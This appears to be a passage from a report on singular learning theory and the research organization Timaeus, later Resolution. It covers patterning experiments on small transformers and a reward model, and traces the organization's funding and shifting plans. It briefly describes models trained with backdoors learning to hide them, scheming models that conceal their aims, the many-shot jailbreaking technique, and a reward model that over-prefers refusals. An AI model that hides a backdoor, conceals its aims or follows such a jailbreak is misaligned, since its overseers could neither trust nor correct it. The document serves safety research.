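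The researchers first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. The susceptibilities of the model's 16 heads linked this circuit to repeated sequences in the text. The researchers then trained new models, four for each setting, in which the words most strongly linked to the circuit counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. At zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At two and four, they formed earlier and more strongly, and models at four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

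The result confirms that changing particular data can change a particular circuit. It is weaker evidence that anyone needs SLT to do so, since a person who knew what induction heads do could have searched the text for repeated phrases. The measurements also took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows faster with model size than the compute needed to measure susceptibilities.

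In the harder bracket experiment, the researchers wanted to control whether a network learned to check nesting or to count brackets, without showing it any string on which the two rules disagree. They took 30 networks from an earlier study by other researchers, picked the three that came closest to checking nesting and the three that came closest to counting, and compared their susceptibilities on 1,024 strings.

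Two kinds of string stood out. The first was a correct string with two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". According to the susceptibilities, adding these would raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so favour counting. The second, such as "))()", had opening and closing counts that differed by two, and more brackets closed than opened for most of its length. By the same measure, adding these would raise the LLC of the counting solution and so favour nesting. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the extra examples did not reveal the right answer directly.

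Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the withheld strings, where only the nesting rule gives the right answer. Average accuracy was 31 percent with the original data. It fell to 0.4 percent with the strings meant to favour counting, and rose to 49.7 percent with those meant to favour nesting.

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but only the first happened for the predicted reason. The second set of strings was meant to make counting more complex, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, and more so for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for an equation that holds only for very small changes. They attribute the weaker effect to how common such strings already were in the original data.

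A developer could not easily apply this procedure to a hidden alignment failure. The researchers already had networks that used each rule, and could tell these networks apart by testing them on the strings left out of the training data. They also didn't compare their choice of strings with one made by a method that needs less computation.

### A practical test on a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the method to reward models' preference for long or heavily formatted answers. They trained a reward model based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 74,508 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They measured its bias on RM-Bench, a benchmark with three kinds of comparison. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer is in the Hard ones, and the two answers match in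 style in the Normal ones.

The researchers measured how each training pair affected the loss on these groups, then reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. They either set one target for each group or divided the groups by subject and set 15 targets. For pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark of reward models.

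| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gain on Hard roughly equals the loss on Easy, as one would expect if the model had become less sensitive to style but no more accurate in judging substance.

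The three-target version also made the model much more likely to prefer a refusal. As a result, on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers suspected that the cause was the changed weight of 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring the original weight of those pairs removed about two-thirds of the damage and kept the gain on Hard comparisons. The 15-target version avoided most of the damage without this fix, but did worse on RewardBench 2.

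The weights also worked on other models without new measurements. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 on a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model with a different architecture.

This experiment supports the claim that susceptibilities can guide changes to training data at a useful scale. It is less direct evidence about internal structure, because the measured properties were losses on a benchmark. Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that their method is closely related to influence functions, an established way to estimate how a training example affects a model's predictions. They also made changes much larger than those for which the theory guarantees a result, so the success of the chosen direction is an experimental finding. They used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing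 their settings.

### Detection, complexity and generalization

Detecting dangerous capabilities or values as they form is the promised use of SLT with the least support. The experiments on small transformers show that the LLC can reveal changes that do not show up in the loss, but the structures involved were harmless and the researchers studied them afterwards. None of these experiments caught a dangerous capability during training or gave a developer time to prevent one.

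The case for the LLC as a measure of complexity is stronger. The LLC has an exact definition, and estimates of it agree with theory where the true value is known. The estimates also rise with the precision that language models need in their weights. Other work also uses the measure, including *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). For large models, though, nobody knows how far the estimates are from the true values. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the only theoretically justified value of β is too small to give stable estimates in their experiments.

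A science of generalization would have to predict how a network will behave in new situations from its data and structure. The bracket experiment comes closest, because measurements on existing networks predicted which way new ones would shift on strings they had never seen. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) has since applied susceptibilities in another field, but this is weaker evidence than an independent repeat of the original experiment. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains, a susceptibility describes how a posterior around the current weights would respond, while a developer wants to know what the network will do when training continues. Wang and Murfet's retrained networks suggest that the two are related, at least for small models and simple choices.

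### Are simpler methods good enough?

In an online discussion of SLT, a critic doubted that methods based on a model's internals would improve much on simple ones without substantial advances in science. The critic was mainly concerned with scheming models, which behave well to hide other aims. Researchers have no such model to examine, so they cannot easily check whether a technique would work on one. An SLT researcher asked whether verified, nontrivial predictions about instruction tuning and RLHF would change the critic's mind. The critic replied that interesting predictions would, as would a notable improvement in predicting behaviour, even if only in some cases. The researcher conceded that there was not yet any practical proof.

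The reward model experiment partly meets this test. Reward models are a central component of RLHF, and the researchers used their measurements to steer the model's preferences and to trace most of a failure to particular training pairs. But the experiment does not show a clear advantage over simpler methods. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while it runs, had improved Hard accuracy by up to 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its designers also used RM-Bench to build it. SteerRM was tested on different reward models, so these gains are only roughly comparable to patterning's 14.2 points. SteerRM needs no retraining, while patterning took about 2,000 hours on advanced chips before retraining began.

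Wang, Donoway and Murfet also tried reweighting the pairs by length alone. This raised Hard accuracy to 72.0 percent but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3 percent and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 much more. They matched the strength of this baseline to that of patterning rather than tuning it, and they acknowledge that tuning might improve it. The best reward model in their comparison reached 93.5 percent on Hard after training on a much larger, curated collection, so developers who can get more data have a stronger option.

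Style bias is also a favourable case because a benchmark can vary an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. To apply the same method to scheming, a developer would need a measurement that distinguishes a model with good aims from one that is hiding bad aims.

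## How the case changed in posts, job notices and funding applications

Timaeus wrote its updates, job notices and funding applications partly to persuade, so they are better evidence of its plans than of its results. But they are dated, and many give reasons, so reading them in order shows how the argument moved from phase transitions to training data and lets readers check early promises against later reports.

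### 2023: six months to test the idea

Soon after publishing the July 2023 agenda, the four founders asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund projects. They wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. They planned to finish analysing the toy networks, repeat the analysis for induction heads, and look for phase transitions in other models with known circuits. At each transition they would examine the network's mechanisms and compare them with the structures at the end of training. They also expected the agenda to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

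Timaeus later reported a starting budget of $145,000. Almost all of it came from this appeal. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, one of the lead donors, also advised the new organization.

When Timaeus launched in October 2023, its founders still thought the strongest criticism of the agenda was that it was uncertain how common phase transitions are. They also announced a longer-term aim of developing understanding-based evaluations, which are safety tests that examine how a model computes its answers as well as the answers themselves.

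The application had listed models to study and measurements to make, but it set no threshold for how much structure had to form in transitions for the agenda to count as viable. That left the founders much room for judgment when the results came in.

### February 2024: stages replace transitions

Four months after the launch, Timaeus reported being much more confident that researchers could estimate SLT's quantities at a useful scale and that structure in networks forms in distinct steps. The second claim had changed because of results from the 3-million-parameter language model and a 50,000-parameter regression model. In both, the team found periods of learning that were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but did not necessarily happen within a few training steps. The team therefore began to call these periods "developmental stages", a term from biology.

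This change clearly followed from results, and it affected the safety argument as well as the vocabulary. In the 2023 plan, evaluators would use sudden changes to decide when to look. A slow stage gives them more time to act, but its beginning is harder to notice. Wentworth's defence of the agenda had also relied on dangerous surprises arriving abruptly. Timaeus no longer predicted that all structure forms in stages, only that enough of the important structure does for the approach to be viable. That is a reasonable reading of the experiments, but a weaker claim than the founders had set out to test. Two of the papers Timaeus listed in the update were mostly or entirely finished before the launch, so the organization's own research accounted for only part of the evidence.

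In the same update, Timaeus described developmental interpretability as "a first step, not the end goal" and said it was impatient to connect the theory to central problems in alignment. It announced two more research directions. "Structural generalization" would study which internal structures are involved when a model's predictions change on new kinds of input. The "geometry of program synthesis" would study why training tends to reach some solutions rather than others, in the hope of explaining goal-directedness and power-seeking. Timaeus called both multi-year programmes, and at the time it had enough money to last until October.

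### July 2024: a turn to present-day problems

By the summer Timaeus had raised about $800,000 in total, enough to operate until January 2025. In its second Manifund application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it asked for another $670,000 over eight months. It wanted to know how deeply safety training changes a model, and what happens to the model's internal computation when developers train it to refuse harmful requests.

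The application proposed four main projects:

- **Deceptive alignment.** Hubinger and colleagues had trained language models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour, called backdoors, and found that training against the behaviour could teach a model to hide it better. They suspected that training favours the simplest modification. Timaeus wanted to test this explanation with the free energy formula and refined LLCs.
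- **Backdoor detection.** A model with a backdoor may compute differently on inputs that look almost the same. An LLC measured on each kind of input might reveal the difference.
- **Many-shot jailbreaking.** An attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests until the real model follows suit. Timaeus proposed to study how the model's way of computing changes over the course of such a prompt.
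- **A minimal understanding-based evaluation.** This would build on the other work and test the result on models with deliberately planted deception or backdoors.

Timaeus said it changed direction because the questions suited its methods, would prepare it to study a "sharp left turn" (a point at which a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not), and were necessary steps towards understanding-based evaluations. It did not argue that advanced AI would arrive sooner than expected. Timaeus presented the new projects as the next step after a successful test, and the impatience it had expressed in February makes that account believable. But it was also raising money, and donors may be more willing to support work on backdoors than on the geometry of loss landscapes. The application does not show how much this influenced the change.

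Timaeus was also optimistic about scale, and considered the LLC ready for models with billions of parameters. But it had worked extensively only with models of a few million parameters, and had done limited work on GPT-2 small, which has over a hundred million. It did warn that with each increase in size, researchers would need time to find suitable settings and run checks.

A job notice from the same month shows which parts of the plan were closest to starting. Timaeus was looking for two research assistants, at $35 an hour for six months, to scale up LLC estimates and to measure how easily safety training can be reversed and how susceptible models are to jailbreaking. Only those two safety topics had partial funding in the application. The notice did not mention deceptive alignment, backdoor detection or the new evaluation, which had no funding yet.

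### A donor's reservations

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR AI, supported the application and explained why in a public comment. Gleave was impressed by the team, its output in a short time, and its part in making the study of training popular among interpretability researchers. But Gleave had not evaluated the research in depth, did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable, and asked others not to defer on that point. Gleave was also sceptical of this kind of theory in general, having seen elegant approximations explain rather little. One example was the neural tangent kernel, an earlier mathematical account of how very wide networks learn. If SLT proved a dead end, Gleave expected Timaeus to recognize it and move to something else.

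Gleave disclosed two small conflicts of interest. He advised Timaeus informally, meeting with the team about once a month, and had no authority over anyone there. Hoogland also worked from FAR AI's shared office, which might earn a little more if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and wrote that such conflicts were acceptable if donors disclosed them. Gleave's endorsement is evidence about the team from someone who knew it well, but it adds almost nothing to the scientific case for SLT.

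### 2025: several timelines, and a case built on data

The application raised $80,680, about 12 percent of what Timaeus had asked for. In a progress comment early in 2025, Hoogland wrote that the team had gone straight to the last of the four projects, the understanding-based evaluation, both because the proposal was not fully funded and because progress elsewhere had opened up new possibilities. Hoogland did not say in the comment which reason mattered more.

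Timaeus as a whole was not short of money by then. In its review of 2024, it reported having about $2.5 million for 2025, nearly four times what it had sought on Manifund, and a staff of eight that would soon grow to as many as twelve. Some of that money may have been reserved for other work, so Timaeus may not have been able to pay for all four projects, but a lack of funds does not fully explain why it dropped them.

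In the review, Timaeus also described a clearer theory of change, meaning the steps by which its research would reduce risk, and a research portfolio meant to be useful whether advanced AI came soon or late. Work on current models might improve safety within six to twelve months. New interpretability methods would follow, and after two years or more the theory might lead to better ways of choosing training data. Timaeus did cite timelines here, writing that AI progress was accelerating and its mission was becoming more urgent. It also wanted to do near-term work because it could test its tools on real systems, and because practical results would give it the credibility to influence how companies build more advanced models.

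Timaeus chose two near-term projects with the UK AI Security Institute. The first, "singular psychometrics", would use SLT to tell whether a model had memorized a benchmark or had the ability it was meant to test. This was the new form of the understanding-based evaluation, with a more modest goal than detecting planted deception. The second was about how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy them from a company's computers. Timaeus expected to finish both by April 2025. The topics fit the institute's interest in evaluation and security, but the review does not say which partner proposed them.

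Job notices changed more slowly than the essays. In January 2025, Timaeus advertised four positions and hoped to scale its experiments to models with about 100 billion parameters. It listed the development of language models, near-term applications and theoretical foundations as its research areas. The near-term applications now included backdoor detection and the risk of weight theft. Neither structural generalization nor the geometry of program synthesis appeared by name, though the position paper published soon afterwards covered many of the same topics. A notice that closed in September 2025 repeated the three areas almost word for word.

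Meanwhile, its leaders had begun to explain the work differently, describing the discrete changes in training as something researchers would have to work to uncover. In *Embryology of AI*, a mid-2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hoogland recalled the original hope that if the important changes during training were far fewer than the parameters, studying them would make a huge network manageable. Murfet added that nobody really expected to see hundreds of clear step changes in a large model, and that researchers would need finer instruments to find structure inside a process that looks fairly uniform from outside.

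In July 2025 Timaeus restated its case in a short essay that began with training data instead of phase transitions, which had no part in the main argument. The essay rested on Hoogland's argument that alignment uses ordinary training methods and differs from other training mainly in the choice of data. Timaeus conceded that even success would not guarantee safety on its own and would leave more of the risk for other areas of safety work to manage.

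### Early 2026: reading and writing become the programme

By January 2026 the job notices had changed too. Timaeus' *Research scientist and research engineer roles* listed "spectroscopy", which uses susceptibilities to find structure inside a network, and patterning as its research areas. Timaeus planned to extend spectroscopy to models with up to 20 billion parameters and eventually use it to help detect misalignment. The near-term example for patterning was stopping reward models from favouring certain formats.

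The April notice, the last before the merger, still listed both programmes. Neither notice listed developmental interpretability as a programme. By then Timaeus had about 20 people, and its funders included the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.

New tools are the most likely reason for this change, because Wang and Murfet published their first patterning experiments in the same month as the January notice. However, Timaeus tied the January positions to specific grants lasting six months to a year, and it didn't explain in either notice whether the grants followed the research plan or helped to shape it.

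The deadlines for two earlier forecasts had passed by this point. The founders had expected concrete alignment techniques within two years of mid-2023, and patterning, the organization's first method for changing what a network learns, took about two and a half, a small delay for basic research. Timaeus did less well on its early 2025 goal of showing safety improvements in frontier models within six to twelve months. A year later it still described the work on reward models as a near-term application, and its main test of the idea used an open model with 9 billion parameters.

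### The merger and the grant

When Timaeus's researchers joined the team from the UK AI Security Institute in June 2026, they called the new nonprofit Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a startup was already called Sequent. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, a theorem that SLT depends on.

SLT became one of several approaches that Resolution planned to use, alongside game theory, the study of the personas that models adopt, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Its founders wrote that SLT might supply "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour) "but not the settings for those knobs" (what that behaviour should be). Scalable oversight might provide the settings, and SLT might show which shortcuts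 a model is likely to learn under that oversight.

This division of labour made explicit a limit that Timaeus had already conceded in July 2025. In its 2023 founding announcement, Timaeus had also expected its agenda to broaden over time. The main change in 2026 was to the plan for dealing with this limit. One organization would now work on the missing parts as well.

The founders justified the merger mostly by timing. They thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years, that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier, and that AI systems could now speed up research if an organization could afford to use them heavily. Timaeus had already been moving toward greater use of AI in research, and wrote in its April notice that checking the work of AI assistants had replaced carrying out research as the main bottleneck. Resolution's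 founders did not cite a failed SLT result as a reason to diversify, but they warned that every one of their bets could fail.

They also gave funding as a reason, because they expected one large organization to raise money more easily than several small ones. They first aimed to raise $100–150 million. In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. The base grant was $108 million, and the other $52 million depended on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The announcement does not date that conversation, so it is unclear how much the prospect of a large grant had shaped the plan.

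In October, *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reported an early product of the investment in automation. AI agents had translated the proof of resolution of singularities into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, lets mathematicians rewrite a singular shape in coordinates that make it much easier to analyse, and Watanabe used it to derive the learning coefficient. A Resolution researcher first worked with the agents on a 112-page plan. The translation took about a week and 600,000 lines of code, and it cost an estimated $135,000, nearly as much as Timaeus's entire starting budget.

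In its own published account, Resolution told Clark's readers that it had already used the result to extend parts of SLT. It hoped to automate more of the theory and understand sampling better, and so improve patterning. Sampling is a sensible target because every LLC and susceptibility estimate depends on it. But a checked proof of Hironaka's theorem does not by itself show that a sampler converges or that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning.

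### What became of the four projects

Hoogland closed the second Manifund project in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. The team had not completed any of the four projects as proposed.

The deceptive alignment project had the most influence on later work. Its conceptual side became the 2025 position paper, and Hoogland said its applied side led to the work on patterning and reward-model bias. Timaeus had originally proposed using refined LLCs to study why training against a backdoor can hide it, but Hoogland did not report that experiment.

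Timaeus never built a backdoor detector. Hoogland reported that someone else had independently proposed and completed a similar project using Bayesian influence functions, which are closely related to LLCs measured on particular data. That success somewhat supports the original idea, but it isn't evidence that Timaeus could deliver it.

The team did not study many-shot jailbreaking either, but it looked at related questions in a later project on drawing out a model's abilities without retraining it.

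The understanding-based evaluation became a project called singular psychometrics. Timaeus expected to finish it by the end of March 2025 but never published it. Hoogland explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas, such as item response theory, a statistical method for working out what each question in a test measures. Some of what remained went into the study of compression by Urdshals and colleagues, with money from the UK AI Security Institute. That study is not a safety evaluation, so Timaeus had still not met the aim it announced at its launch and called a core goal in 2024.

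Timaeus attributed these outcomes to incomplete funding and "inevitable changes in priorities". Incomplete funding is a plausible reason for not starting all four projects. It explains the psychometrics project less well, because Timaeus had a partner and a much larger budget when it did that work, and Hoogland's explanation was that the research had lost value.

### The risk of speeding up AI

A theory that explains how networks learn could also help companies build more capable ones. Murfet discussed this openly before Timaeus existed. SLT might one day explain scaling laws, the regular way models improve as developers add data and computing power. Engineers could then get more improvement from the same resources, or give smaller systems abilities such as learning from examples in a prompt. Murfet again drew on the history of steam engines, which thermodynamics made more powerful as well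 as easier to understand.

Murfet thought theoretical research was probably harmful on balance if AI developers could not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, by trial and error alone. But Murfet believed they already knew enough to reach AGI, though not enough to align it, and concluded that "we have to take some risks".

Rapid progress since then has made it more plausible that AGI would arrive without SLT, but SLT could still bring it sooner and leave less time for alignment. The argument works only if SLT helps alignment enough to outweigh the lost time. Timaeus's later view that alignment and capabilities work use the same methods makes this harder to judge.

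The founders planned a confidential assessment of this risk in their first application and included a fellowship to carry it out. They thought the risk was low for the following year but were less sure about the longer term. At the launch, they promised to have institutional arrangements in place by the end of the six-month project and said in reply to a reader that they did not publish by default. The February 2024 update did not mention the arrangements or the assessment, though a confidential assessment might leave no public trace.

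The publication policy then became more open. In July 2024 Timaeus intended to publish by default, with exceptions for capability risk, and promised to assess each project separately. In 2026 Resolution planned to publish openly and quickly after a dual-use review, which checks whether research could also do harm. Its founders wanted other organizations to be able to build on the work. Their launch post did not specify who would carry out the review or what would lead Resolution to withhold a result.
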